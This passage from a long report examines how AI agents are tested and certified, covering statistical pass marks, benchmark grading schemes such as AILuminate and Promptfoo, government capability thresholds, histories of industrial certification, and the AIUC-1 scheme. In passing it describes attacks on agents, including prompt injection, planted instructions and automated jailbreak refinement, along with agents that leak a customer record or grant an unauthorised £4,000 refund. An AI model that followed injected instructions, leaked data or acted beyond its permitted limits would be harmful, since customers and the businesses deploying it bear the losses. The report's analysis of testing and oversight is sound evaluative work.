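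The choice of headings was part of the cause. The language model that judged the conversations had flagged many of the problems, with notes about suspected bugs in 125 of a set of 220 conversations. But it could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation. Of the 114 notes about order confirmations or the contents of the customer's cart, 113 were filed under brand voice. The gate did not use any of the three scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule, so changing the judge's cut-off would not have helped.

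### What 300 clean tests show

Suppose the agent gets 300 independent probes and doesn't fail any of them. Its true failure rate, p, need not be zero, because an agent that fails occasionally could have been lucky. The chance of 300 clean results in a row is (1 − p)^300. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1.0%

Statisticians often approximate this as 3/n and call it the rule of three. A perfect result on 300 probes is still consistent with a failure rate of 1%, which would mean 100 failures a month if the retailer gets 10,000 emails in that time.

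The bound rises if the probes are not independent. garak normally collects five replies to each prompt, so 300 replies could come from only 60 prompts. If the agent responds the same way to all five copies of a prompt, the retailer has effectively seen 60 results, and the bound is about 5%. The bound also rises if the detector misses failures. If it catches 80% of them, the original 1% becomes about 1.2%.

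Even with perfect detection and independent probes, the 1% bound applies only to the pool of probes the vendor drew from. Suppose 2% of the retailer's real emails concern orders in a foreign currency, the agent gets all of these wrong, and none of the vendor's probes mentions currency. The agent would pass all 300 probes and then fail on at least 2% of real emails, twice the rate the bound seems to allow.

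Probes can also make an agent look worse than it would be in ordinary use, because vendors fill their tests with attacks, while most customers ask routine questions, such as where their parcel is. But the same probes may be weaker than the attacks a determined person would try. *AILuminate* describes a preliminary study by the company PRISM Eval, whose software repeatedly revised its attacks on a model. In fewer than five rounds, the effectiveness of a prompt could rise from 8% to 78%.

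MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* acknowledges that experts wrote all of the prompts, that none are real, and that the tests have only "negative predictive power". The tests can reveal a problem, but a good result means only that the testers didn't find a critical one.

The retailer could get a more useful bound by drawing 300 emails at random from last month's inbox and having people check the agent's replies. If they found no failures, the retailer could reasonably conclude that the agent fails less than about 1% of the time on emails like last month's. This bound still wouldn't cover attackers, who can keep changing their emails until one works.

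### Grades as pass marks

Vendors often turn scores into grades, and buyers then use the grades as pass marks. RiskRubric converts a score from 0 to 100 into a letter from A to F. Sima described it at launch as a "clear, objective standard".

According to Catteddu, the partner companies that run the tests under the new version must keep their raw results for audit, produce stable scores when they repeat a test and disclose when they are rating their own products. These are sensible rules for producing a score, but they don't explain why one score should get an A and a slightly lower one a B. Catteddu's announcement gives the weight of every pillar but not the score boundaries between letter grades.

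In the earlier example of the stolen customer record, the agent's RiskRubric total ranged from 74.4 to 85.2, depending on which pillars the failure counted under. If a B started at 80 (an invented figure), the choice of pillars would determine whether the agent got a B. ReversingLabs, a software security company, quotes a practitioner who suggests requiring an A in security and privacy for applications that handle sensitive customer data, and accepting a B for a low-risk internal chatbot. If a company followed this advice, RiskRubric's grade boundaries would determine which models it could use.

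Promptfoo's *Risk Scoring* publishes its arithmetic, so it is possible to see what its default settings imply. Promptfoo, a testing tool, gives each vulnerability a risk score from 0 to 10. The score starts with 4 points for a critical type of failure, 3 for a high-severity one or 2 for a medium one. Promptfoo then adds points for how often the attack works and how easy it is. For a simple attack that works a fraction s of the time, the total is

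severity + 2.8 + 3.2s

Promptfoo suggests, as an example deployment rule, blocking a system that scores above 7.0. If the tests find only one vulnerability, the system's score is that vulnerability's score. In that case, the rule blocks a system if simple attacks get it to produce harmful content more than about 6% of the time. The threshold is 37.5% for prompt injection, which has high severity by default, and nearly 69% for bias, which has medium severity.

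A buyer who sees only "block above 7.0" wouldn't guess that the rule allows an agent to give biased answers to two out of three attacks, though harmful content may be that much worse than bias.

### Grading against other models

AILuminate mostly grades systems by comparing them with others instead of setting fixed limits. MLCommons sends each system 12,000 confidential prompts, calculates the percentage of replies that violate its safety rules, and divides this by the percentage for a reference system. The last column of the following scale shows what each grade would mean in an invented example where 240 of the reference system's 12,000 replies broke the rules.

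| Grade | Rule | Violations in 12,000 replies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Excellent | At most 0.1% of replies | 12 or fewer |
| Very Good | At most half the reference rate | 13 to 120 |
| Good | Between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate | 121 to 359 |
| Fair | At least 1.5 times, but less than 3 times | 360 to 719 |
| Poor | At least 3 times the reference rate | 720 or more |

To set the reference rate, MLCommons takes the two best-scoring models that have fewer than 15 billion parameters and fairly open weights, and uses the worse result. At least two such models therefore always get "Good" or better, however unsafe they are in absolute terms. MLCommons describes "Good" as a competitive level of safety given the current state of the art. As small models improve, the reference rate should fall, and an unchanged system can drop from "Good" to "Fair".

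The developers argue that comparison also takes care of most of the detector's bias, since false alarms affect the reference system as well. This is too optimistic if false alarms are common. Suppose the reference system truly fails 1% of the time and another system 4% of the time. With perfect detection, the second system would be "Poor". The detector from the earlier example would flag 5.75% of the first system's replies and 8% of the second's. That is a ratio of only 1.4, which earns a "Good". (AILuminate's real detector may be much better than this one, though its developers do acknowledge that a result's margin of error can span several grades.)

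"Excellent" is the only absolute grade, and the developers set it above what current systems achieved to encourage progress. According to MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, no system had earned it on either the original safety benchmark or the later jailbreak version. False alarms may be part of the reason, because even a flawless system can expect an "Excellent" only if the detector wrongly flags no more than about one good reply in 1,000.

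The developers wanted a single top-level grade for people without technical training who ask, "Should I buy this system?" But MLCommons warns that a good result doesn't mean a model is safe. Providers can also keep their systems out of the published results, as xAI, Tencent and NVIDIA each did with one model.

### Thresholds for frontier models

Frontier AI developers write many of the capability thresholds themselves. In a safety framework, a developer typically names a dangerous ability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and describes the safeguards it will add once a model has that ability. The developer usually also runs the tests and decides whether the model has reached the threshold.

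The practical case for letting a developer set its own threshold is that it knows its model better than anyone outside and can revise the threshold quickly when it learns something new. But the developer also pays for the safeguards and loses sales if they delay a release, so it has a reason to set the threshold high or to read an ambiguous result generously.

The quality of these frameworks varies widely. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), outside reviewers gave Anthropic's framework a B−, OpenAI's a C+, Google DeepMind's a C and Meta's a C−. DeepSeek and Mistral each got an F. The grades cover each framework as a whole, not just its thresholds, and reflect the reviewers' views of what a good framework should contain. The institute campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, so a company that sees those dangers differently could fairly dispute the grades.

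The US government now sets a capability threshold too. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, requires officials to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models. The Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) determines the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials.

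The order classifies the benchmarking process, but it gives no figure for the threshold and doesn't specify whether officials may publish one. Reports often describe the threshold itself as classified, which goes slightly beyond the text. Officials can share their assessments with developers "as appropriate". The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) expects the process to operate as a classified intelligence function, without public rulemaking.

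When a model crosses the threshold, its developer can volunteer to give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Crossing the threshold does not count as failing. The order states that it doesn't authorise mandatory licensing, although *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system.

The government has also kept the details of this voluntary framework private. Officials finished it by the August deadline, but Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing that month. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House had not released the framework, and Conner found that it was still unreleased in mid-October.

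Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and more than two dozen other groups wrote to the president in September asking for the framework's standards and requirements. They accepted that some parts might have to stay secret but argued that a framework shared only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. A small developer can't easily decide whether to volunteer if it doesn't know which models the framework covers.

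Developers could train their models on published test tasks, so the government has a good reason to keep the tasks secret, as MLCommons does with its official prompts. But MLCommons publishes the rule that turns results into grades, and the government could likewise describe the abilities that make a model "covered" without releasing the tasks. Publishing that description might help a developer stop just short of the threshold, or reveal to foreign governments what worries the NSA. Those risks are real, but they would depend on how precise the description was, and even a vague one would be more useful than none.

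### Whether a pass mark can be purely technical

A test can estimate how often an agent fails, but whoever sets the pass mark must decide how many failures are acceptable and who will suffer from them.

In the earlier example, the agent saved £2 per email, and each leak cost the retailer £2,000 and the customer £9,000. If the retailer counts only its own losses, it breaks even at one leak in 1,000 emails (2/2,000). If it counts its customers' losses too, it breaks even at one in 5,500 (2/11,000). Either figure could be the pass mark, and testing the agent can't determine which one to use.

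The decision also affects how much testing the retailer must do. By the rule of three, it would need about 3,000 randomly chosen emails without a leak to support the looser pass mark, and about 16,500 to support the stricter one.

Even in bridge engineering, the pass mark depends on human judgment as well as physics. Engineers can use physics to predict the load at which a bridge will fall, but people decide how large a safety margin to add. A larger margin costs money that they could have spent on something else.

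Relative grading means accepting whatever amount of harm today's systems cause, though nobody has to state an acceptable amount. If every chatbot became twice as unsafe, their AILuminate grades from "Good" down to "Poor" would stay the same. The rules about what counts as unsafe also involve values. AILuminate's developers acknowledge that they wrote their standard in line with American cultural norms and did not hold a public comment period.

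Technical knowledge can still rule out pass marks that are impossible to meet or to check. With the detector described earlier, no agent could reliably keep its flagged share below 3%, and 300 probes are too few to show that an agent leaks fewer than one record in 1,000 emails. Someone who doesn't know the statistics could easily choose a mark like these. But several marks remain, and choosing among them means deciding how much harm to accept.

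### Leaving the choice to customers

Vendors can answer that their customers make this decision. Fiddler, which sells monitoring software for AI systems, advises organisations to base thresholds on their own risk tolerance, legal requirements and business context "rather than using universal cutoffs". This is good advice, because a hospital and a shoe shop shouldn't have the same limit for wrong answers, and the vendor knows less about either business than the people who run it.

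Many customers will probably keep the default settings. Fiddler recommends studying how scores are distributed across representative data, testing the threshold, and then monitoring false positives and false negatives. A bank can hire people to do that, but a retailer may have no one who knows what those terms mean, and may have bought the software partly to avoid needing that expertise.

Changing the defaults can also cost money. Vanta, which sells compliance software, has a built-in risk rubric, but customers need its Advanced Risk Management feature to customise the scoring. Promptfoo lets enterprise customers change its severity levels. For everyone else, the vendor in effect decides how risks are rated. Vendors could test their argument by publishing the share of customers who ever change a default.

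A harder problem for the vendors' argument is that its "customer" is the retailer. The people whose records might leak don't buy the software or see its settings. Even a retailer that studies every threshold has a financial reason to accept one leak in 1,000 emails when its own customers would want a much stricter limit.

Liability law could narrow that gap. If the retailer had to pay each victim the full £9,000, its own break-even point would become one leak in 5,500, and leaving the choice to the retailer would be much less worrying. But customers would have to discover the leak, trace it to the retailer's agent and make a claim. Many would never do so, and the retailer would still pay for only some of the harm.

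A public body could instead set a minimum standard and let buyers choose stricter ones. It would have to write different limits for different uses, which is slow, and hear from the people who bear the losses. Government involvement doesn't guarantee that those people are consulted. Under the June order, the NSA Director consults only other officials about which models to cover.

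## How private test categories became compulsory in other industries

Public bodies usually base a minimum standard on categories that a private organisation already uses and that buyers or insurers may have required for years. If the same happens with AI trust dimensions, the retailer will have less freedom to choose its own pass mark, because an insurer or a large business customer will ask for a particular certificate.

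Something like this has already happened with electrical goods, business software, operating systems, medical devices and bonds. The results range from a probable success to helping cause a financial crisis.

### How a voluntary standard becomes compulsory

A de facto standard is a set of requirements that no law prescribes but people must meet in practice. A seller that ignores it will lose business.

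Bodies such as ISO write consensus standards through a formal procedure in which a committee of interested parties drafts the text, outsiders comment on it, and the committee tries to settle their objections. These standards are voluntary, and many people ignore them.

A legal rule comes from a legislature or regulator, and the state can enforce it.

These terms overlap because "consensus" describes how people wrote the requirements, while "de facto" and "legal" describe why others can't avoid them. One company's private checklist can become a de facto standard without any consensus procedure, and a law can later refer to it.

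Five routes lead from a voluntary scheme to a compulsory one:

- **Buyers' contracts:** A few large customers refuse to sign without a particular report. Once suppliers have the report, smaller customers ask for it too, since asking costs them nothing.
- **Insurance terms:** An insurer charges more for products without an approved mark, or won't cover them.
- **Public procurement:** A government buys only products that have passed an evaluation. Sellers don't want to maintain a separate version for the government, so the requirement affects everyone's product.
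- **Reference in law:** A regulation names a private standard, mark or grade. The private body's decisions then have legal effects.
- **Training of auditors:** Thousands of assessors learn one set of headings and build their templates around it. This doesn't oblige anyone to do anything, but it makes the scheme much harder to replace.

### Underwriters Laboratories

In 1893 William Henry Merrill Jr., a young electrical engineer, inspected the electrical installations at the Chicago world's fair. Many were new and unproven, and posed serious risks of shock and fire. He founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) the next year, according to UL Research Institutes' *Our History*.

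Fire insurers had a use for Merrill's work because they paid when a faulty switch burned down a building. He and two staff completed 75 tests in the first year. In 1898 UL published its first list of approved fittings and devices, and from 1901 the insurers' national association, the National Board of Fire Underwriters, sponsored UL.

UL categorized products by type, such as sockets, switches and wires, and tested each type for a few physical hazards. An inspector who saw the UL label on a switch knew fairly precisely what UL had checked.

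The scheme spread first through insurance. *Fire Protection History-Part 49* (Schulte, 2011) reprints a 1912 speech in which the association's president told members that UL's work "continues to grow in volume and usefulness". Local authorities later wrote electrical codes that required approved equipment, which turned a private list into a legal requirement in many places. The US workplace safety regulator also lists the laboratories whose approval it accepts, and UL is now one of several.

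No general US law requires the UL mark on a household lamp. But a manufacturer will struggle to get a lamp without the mark into many large shops, so in practice it is a condition of sale. Brundage and colleagues report that the mark appears on 22 billion products a year.

### SOC 2

When a company outsources its payroll, the payroll firm's mistakes end up in the company's accounts. The company's financial auditor therefore needs to know whether the payroll firm's controls work. In 1992 the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) issued SAS 70, a standard that let one auditor examine the payroll firm and share the report with the auditors of all its customers.

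SAS 70 had no fixed list of security requirements. A payroll firm, for example, chose its own control objectives, and the auditor reported on those. This suited accountants, who could read the report and check whether the objectives covered what they needed. But software and hosting companies began to call themselves "SAS 70 certified", and buyers took this as proof of good security. No such certification existed, and a company could get a clean report without any control objectives that addressed hacking.

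In 2011 the AICPA replaced SAS 70 with separate reports, including SOC 1 and SOC 2. SOC 1 covers controls that affect customers' financial statements. SOC 2 uses five trust services categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Every SOC 2 report must cover security, and the supplier decides which of the other four to include.

Buyers' contracts made SOC 2 compulsory. Reading a supplier's report was cheaper than sending in an auditor, so large companies asked for one before they would buy software. Start-ups then got a report early to avoid losing a big sale, and vendors such as Vanta sold them software to collect the evidence. Accounting firms had trained staff to produce these reports, so they had a reason to recommend SOC 2 over a less familiar standard.

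The five categories fixed SAS 70's worst problem, because a buyer now knows that every report addresses security. But the supplier still chooses which product the report covers, so a retailer that asks only "Do you have SOC 2?" could get a truthful yes about a product it isn't buying. The supplier also chooses the auditor, and Zeltser writes in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that promises of "fast and easy" audits have threatened the credibility of these reports. Even a report on the right product doesn't have to cover agent-specific risks, such as planted instructions, because SOC 2 is about a company's general controls.

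### Common Criteria

Governments have bought computers according to security ratings since the 1980s. The Common Criteria, which became an international standard in 1999, replaced separate American and European schemes. An evaluation has two parts:

- A protection profile lists the security requirements for a type of product, such as an operating system.
- An evaluation assurance level (EAL), from 1 to 7, expresses how much confidence the evaluation gives that the product meets those requirements.

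The old American ratings had combined a product's security requirements and the thoroughness of its check into one grade. The Common Criteria separated them, as Microsoft Press' *Microsoft Windows Security* explains. This was sensible, since a simple product may deserve a very thorough check. But it also let a product get a high level for a thorough check against weak requirements, and buyers might notice only the level.

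In October 2002 Microsoft announced that Windows 2000 had achieved EAL4, and it "heavily touted" the result, according to Redmond Channel Partner's *Windows and Common Criteria* (2003). The requirements came mainly from the NSA's *Controlled Access Protection Profile* (1999). That profile assumes that users cooperate, that administrators are neither careless nor hostile, and that every system the computer communicates with is under the same management. An office computer used to browse the web does not meet the last assumption.

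The NSA openly described the profile as suitable for protection against "inadvertent or casual attempts" to breach security, not against determined and well-funded attackers. The profile required only EAL3, so Microsoft had gone one level further than it needed to. The extra level gave buyers more confidence that Windows 2000 met the requirements, but it couldn't make the requirements stricter.

Jonathan Shapiro, a security researcher at Johns Hopkins University, argued in *Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation* that an EAL alone "tells you absolutely nothing useful". In his contrived example, you need software that always paints the screen black, but a company builds software that very reliably paints it red and gets it evaluated at EAL4. The evaluation may be perfectly accurate, but the software is still useless to you. His advice for using a system that met only the profile in the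 Windows evaluation began with not connecting it to the Internet.

Shapiro's claim that an EAL4 evaluation need not examine the software at all was less well supported. Even at EAL3, the NSA profile requires functional testing, independent testing and a vulnerability analysis. Shapiro was also developing an operating system that he expected to reach EAL7. He conceded that no more complete profile for operating systems existed at the time, so Microsoft could hardly have chosen a better one.

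Microsoft's defence has some merit too. Its *Windows 2000 Common Criteria Certification* overview said that certified products were not free of all vulnerabilities, and that the evaluation also covered features beyond the profile, such as file encryption and private network connections. Jarvis (2004), in *On Shapiro's Understanding the Windows EAL4 Evaluation*, replied that people often misunderstand and overstate what an assurance level claims. He is right, but this doesn't help a buyer who has seen only "EAL4" in an advertisement. The documents' wording could also mislead. Shapiro (2002), in *Windows 2000 declared secure*, saw the profile's description of the risk to a system's data as "moderate" as a form of "grade inflation" that slightly exaggerated how effective the levels were.

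Public procurement gave the certificate its commercial value. Many US agencies and some private companies would buy only systems that met specified evaluation criteria, and Microsoft noted that the Department of Defense had announced plans to use only evaluated systems. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread across the Internet through computers running Windows 2000 and Windows XP. The profile had assumed that this sort of attack from unmanaged outside systems would not occur. Even so, Windows XP, Windows Server 2003 and Windows Vista Enterprise later got certificates under the same profile.

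### EU product law and the PIP implants

Since 1985 the European Union has written many of its product laws in two layers. The law sets out essential requirements in general terms, for example that a device must not endanger patients. European standards bodies then write detailed harmonised standards. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard that the European Commission has officially listed, authorities must presume that the product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. Lawyers call this a presumption of conformity.

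When a law refers to a voluntary standard, a manufacturer can still use a different method but has to show that it works equally well. That takes time and money, so most manufacturers follow the standard, which makes it close to compulsory.

For many products, the manufacturer can then attach the CE mark and declare conformity itself. Brundage and colleagues consider this fairly effective, because the manufacturer must test the product, keep technical records and accept legal responsibility, and because authorities spot-check products and can order recalls. Riskier products also need an assessment by a notified body, an independent certifier that a national authority has approved.

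The French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) hired the German certifier TÜV Rheinland as its notified body. In March 2010, after a rise in safety reports, French regulators inspected PIP's premises and found that it was using industrial silicone instead of the approved medical grade, according to Taylor Wessing's *Notified Bodies potentially liable to end users of medical devices rules CJEU*. The scandal affected about 300,000 women in as many as 65 countries, and a British report found that PIP implants ruptured at twice the rate of others, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021).

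TÜV Rheinland certified PIP's quality system, meaning how the company organised its manufacturing. TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) argues that the law made it responsible for verifying procedures, not testing finished implants. PIP showed the auditors extensive documents about the approved gel and hid everything about the unapproved one. French criminal courts agreed that TÜV Rheinland was a victim of the fraud.

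A patient who sued in Germany, Elisabeth Schmitt, argued that the auditors would have discovered the fraud from PIP's invoices and delivery notes. The check she had in mind is simple. Suppose each implant takes 300 grams of gel and the company bought 3,000 kilograms of the approved kind, enough for 10,000 implants. If it sold 40,000, the gel in the other 30,000 came from somewhere else. (These figures are invented.)

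Judges have disagreed for more than a decade about whether TÜV Rheinland should have looked:

- In 2015 a French appeals court cleared it of liability, as Medical Xpress' *Court clears German safety body in breast implant scare* (2015) reported.
- In February 2017 the EU's highest court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. But they had to take all necessary steps once they had evidence that a device might not comply. The ruling is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017).
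- In October 2018 France's highest civil court overturned the 2015 decision and called vigilance "an obligation", Medical Xpress (2018) reported.
- In February 2021 the appeals court in Aix-en-Provence ruled that TÜV Rheinland should have noticed "the obvious discrepancy" between the approved gel PIP had bought and the number of implants it had made. It awarded more than 13,000 women €3,000 each, DW reported.
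- In May 2023 the highest court set aside all or part of several appeal rulings, including one from Aix-en-Provence, and sent the dispute to a court in Lyon.
- In 2024 the same court held in two further cases that a certifier could be liable for not making inspections that might have revealed the defect, according to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*.

The courts disagreed about whom the certificate was meant to protect. A German appeals court had rejected Schmitt's claim because the purpose of the certifier's work "was not to protect patients", RAPS reported. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the purpose of that work was to protect the people who use the devices.

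The EU later tightened its rules, and notified bodies must now conduct an unannounced audit once in each certification cycle. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed limiting these audits to cases with a specific cause. The UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum for COM(2025) 1023* adds that certificates would no longer generally expire after five years, and that the Commission expects the package to save €2–5 billion a year.

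Both sides have money at stake. MedTech Europe (2026), which represents manufacturers, argues that fewer routine checks would let certifiers concentrate on real risks. Certifiers, who sell the audits, warned that authorities would often discover a defect only after a suspicion arose or someone was hurt (TÜV-Verband, *Medizinprodukte*, July 2026). PIP is a good example for the certifiers, because surgeons had already used the implants by the time reports from patients gave French regulators a reason to inspect. On 3 December 2026 the European Parliament's health committee voted on the reform, and the TÜV-Verband complained that it had missed a chance to improve patient safety.

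### Credit ratings

In 1909 John Moody began selling investors a publication that graded American railway bonds. Modern grades run from AAA, for the safest bonds, down to D or C, and the boundary between "investment grade" and "speculative grade" is roughly in the middle.

US regulators wrote private bond ratings into their rules. In 1936 the bank regulator barred banks from buying bonds that the recognised rating manuals classed as speculative. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission began using the grades of a few recognised agencies to decide how much capital brokers had to hold, and rules for other kinds of investor followed. In the early 1970s, the agencies had started charging bond issuers instead of investors.

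These changes made a high grade valuable even if nobody believed it. A fund that may hold only investment-grade bonds needs the grade more than it needs an accurate opinion. The issuer pays for the grade, needs it to be as high as possible, and can ask several agencies what they would give.

Before 2008, banks bundled thousands of home loans into securities, and rating agencies gave most of these securities AAA grades. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had rated AAA in 2006, according to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the US government's official investigation. Zeltser says the ratings were inflated partly because issuers paid for them. The choice of category also contributed, because a mortgage security got the same AAA label as a company's bond even though it depended on house prices not falling everywhere at once.

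Credit rating agencies agree almost perfectly with one another, unlike the ESG raters discussed earlier, but their agreement doesn't make their grades valid. The big agencies also largely agreed about mortgage securities, and those ratings were wrong.

In 2010, 74 years after the first bank rule that referred to credit ratings, Congress told federal agencies to remove such references from their rules.

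### Three kinds of failure

| Case | Private categories | Main routes | Main failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Underwriters Laboratories | Product types, each with tests for a few physical hazards | Insurance terms, then local codes and workplace rules | None comparable to the others |
| SAS 70 and SOC 2 | Objectives the company chose, then five fixed categories | Buyers' contracts; training of auditors | Reports that don't cover what the buyer uses |
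| Common Criteria | Protection profiles and seven assurance levels | Public procurement | Requirements that assumed no determined attackers |
| EU product law and PIP | Harmonised standards and an approved quality system | Reference in law | Checks on procedures that missed fraud in the product |
| Credit ratings | Letter grades | Reference in law | Grades that were too high for mortgage securities |

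In all five cases, the assessed company came to pay for its own assessment. Microsoft sponsored the evaluation of Windows 2000, PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, and manufacturers pay UL. This arrangement alone therefore can't explain why some schemes went badly wrong and UL apparently didn't.

If an honest and careful assessor who followed the scheme would still have missed the problem, the fault lies in the category, because the scheme required the assessor to check the wrong thing. Windows 2000 is the clearest case. SAIC, the laboratory that evaluated it, could have done flawless work and still told buyers nothing about whether the system could resist determined attackers.

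People can also exploit a category failure. The standard test for protein in milk measures nitrogen. In 2008 Chinese producers disguised diluted milk by adding melamine, which is rich in nitrogen. The test measured the nitrogen correctly, so the milk passed, and thousands of babies were hospitalized.

A failure of independence occurs when the assessor has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues describe one at Boeing, which certified 96% of the 737 MAX's parts itself before two crashes killed 346 people. Some Boeing employees represented the American aviation regulator, but 39% reported "undue pressure" from management in internal surveys. Brundage and colleagues also describe the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which earned $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million from consulting for it. The failure of credit ratings was also mainly one of independence,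 although their categories were poor too.

A failure of diligence occurs when the assessor should have looked and didn't, or looked carelessly. The court in Aix-en-Provence treated the PIP case as one. By TÜV Rheinland's account, it was a category failure, because the law required a check on procedures. Both could be partly right. An honest auditor could certify implants under the scheme without opening one, but a more suspicious auditor might still have compared the purchases with the sales. Audits generally have a weak record of catching deliberate fraud.

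The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Paying TÜV Rheinland from a public fund would not have required it to test the gel. Stricter requirements for mortgage securities would have helped less while issuers could still choose a lenient rating agency. Even a perfect set of headings does not help if the auditor signs without reading the evidence.

### Whether certification reduced harm

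UL seems to have succeeded, but it is hard to say how well. The 1893 fair ran without a major electrical fire, though it might have done so without Merrill's inspections. In 1922, more than two decades after the first approved list, attendees at the fire insurers' annual meeting were dismayed by the country's fire losses (UL, 2019). This is weak evidence against UL, since many fires have nothing to do with electrical fittings and the number of electrical devices was growing quickly. A convincing study would compare otherwise similar places that started to require approved equipment at different times.

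Commercial aviation has an exceptional safety record compared with other forms of transport. Brundage and colleagues attribute it to many overlapping measures, including approval of new designs, flight testing, compulsory accident reports and government research. Certification probably helped, but the safety record doesn't show how much it contributed relative to the other measures.

The best evidence comes from an experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of factories, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of the readings. These auditors reported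 more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

The experiment tested audits rather than certificates. It also changed several things at once, so it can't show whether independence or diligence mattered more. But it shows that assessment can reduce harm when assessors have good reasons to be accurate. The category was also well suited to testing, because the instruments measured the pollution itself.

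### What carries over to AI

UL could change its tests in response to fires, because the insurers that paid the claims could often trace a fire to a type of fitting. Switches from 1900 and 1905 failed in much the same ways, so what UL learned from a fire stayed useful for years.

AI evaluation vendors have far fewer recorded losses to learn from, and the systems they test change much faster. Brundage and colleagues warn that parts of an AI audit's conclusions may become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend attaching explicit conditions to each finding and automatically withdrawing the finding if the conditions stop holding.

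An invented example shows how much this slows learning. Suppose 2% of uncertified customer service agents cause a serious insurance claim each year, compared with 1% of certified ones. An insurer would need about 2,300 agents of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference in a year, at the usual 5% significance level. If the agents changed so much that only one month's claims were comparable, it would need about 28,000 of each. A difference still wouldn't prove that certification reduced claims, because careful sellers may be more likely to get certified.

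The contrast with electrical goods has limits, though. Some AI failures persist across updates because they don't depend much on the model. An agent that can email any address can leak a customer's record whichever language model it uses, so a check on permissions could stay useful through several updates. AI tests are also cheaper to repeat. A laboratory has to buy and destroy another toaster, while a vendor can run the same probes on an updated agent overnight. Retesting partly makes up for how quickly agents change, but the vendor still won't know which harms its probes have missed.

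The lesson about categories still applies almost fully, since it doesn't depend on loss records. A retailer can ask what the tests behind any "security" score assume about attackers, as the Windows 2000 buyers should have done. An agent that passed tests with cooperative customers and clean web pages is like an operating system that passed tests for a well-behaved office. A certificate for the seller's procedures has the same limit as PIP's certificate.

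The PIP case also suggests a check that works on software. Auditors can compare records that different people keep for different purposes, because a seller who misleads them has to falsify all of them consistently. For an AI agent, an auditor could compare the seller's list of permitted tools with the company's bills from outside services. If the agent supposedly can't send text messages but the phone company billed for 9,000 of them, someone needs to explain the discrepancy.

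Insurance is the part of UL's model that transfers least reliably to AI. Zeltser reports that AIUC, which certifies agents and sells insurance for them, argues that it has a reason to be strict because it would directly bear losses on the agents it certifies. The fire insurers behind UL had the same incentive. This incentive is weaker if the policies exclude the losses that matter most, or if fees from new certificates arrive years before the claims. It also does nothing about harms for which nobody files a claim, such as a leak that the customer never discovers.

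Regulators took decades to remove credit grades from their rules, and AI agents change much faster than bonds. A rule that requires a named AI certificate could stay in force after the tests behind it are out of date, unless the rule expires or requires someone to check at fixed intervals that the certificate still predicts anything. Buyers can put similar safeguards in their contracts, for example by asking for results on the version they will run, and contracts are far easier to change than laws.

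## How AI certification schemes are gaining the force of standards

AIUC-1, the certification scheme behind Intercom's certificate, is spreading in several of the ways that UL and SOC 2 did. Its owner, AIUC, launched in July 2025. By late 2026 several large audit firms could assess sellers against its requirements, and the AICPA, the accountants' institute that wrote SOC 2, had begun to offer SOC 2 and AIUC-1 together. A retailer may soon have to take AIUC's definition of "safety" into account, even if it would never have chosen that definition itself.

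### What AIUC-1 requires

In July 2026, AIUC submitted its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators across countries. The submission includes the full text of the version of AIUC's certification scheme released that month, which has 51 requirements in six domains.

| Domain | Requirements | An example | Third-party tests required |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
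| Data and privacy | 8 | Keep one customer's data from reaching another | None |
| Security | 10 | Filter inputs in real time | Attacks, including prompt injection |
| Safety | 12 | Prevent harmful outputs | Harmful outputs; off-topic outputs; other risks specific to the agent |
| Reliability | 4 | Restrict unsafe tool calls | Invented facts; tool calls |
| Accountability | 15 | Name an approver for each kind of change | None |
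| Society | 2 | Prevent catastrophic misuse | None |

AIUC labels the safeguards under each requirement as either "shoulds" or "mays". It calls one of the mays, human approval for sensitive actions, supplemental, so a seller can apparently pass without it. Five whole requirements also appear to be optional: human review of high-risk outputs, monitoring of AI risks, ways for users to step in, quality management and transparency documents.

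These choices affect human oversight the most. In an appendix, AIUC matches its safeguards to the board's recommended practices. Every safeguard it lists under human oversight is either part of an optional requirement or worded with "may". An agent could therefore earn the certificate even if no person ever approves a refund.

AIUC-1 does rather well on the case of the stolen customer record, though. It has separate mandatory requirements for the three weaknesses that made the theft possible, covering adversarial attacks, limits on data access and restrictions on tool calls. A seller that met all three would have to fix the permissions as well as add a filter.

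AIUC's standard also covers errors like the £4,000 refund on a £40 kettle. AIUC uses an unauthorised refund as an example and lists the evidence it would want: the agent's tool settings, transaction limits and logs, and an outside test. The published text requires a cap on transactions but doesn't limit how high the cap can be.

### What the technical tests cover

Six of the 51 requirements call for third-party tests at least every three months, and AIUC runs these tests itself. The seller must record the scope of the tests, the results and its fixes. None of the six requirements sets a maximum failure rate.

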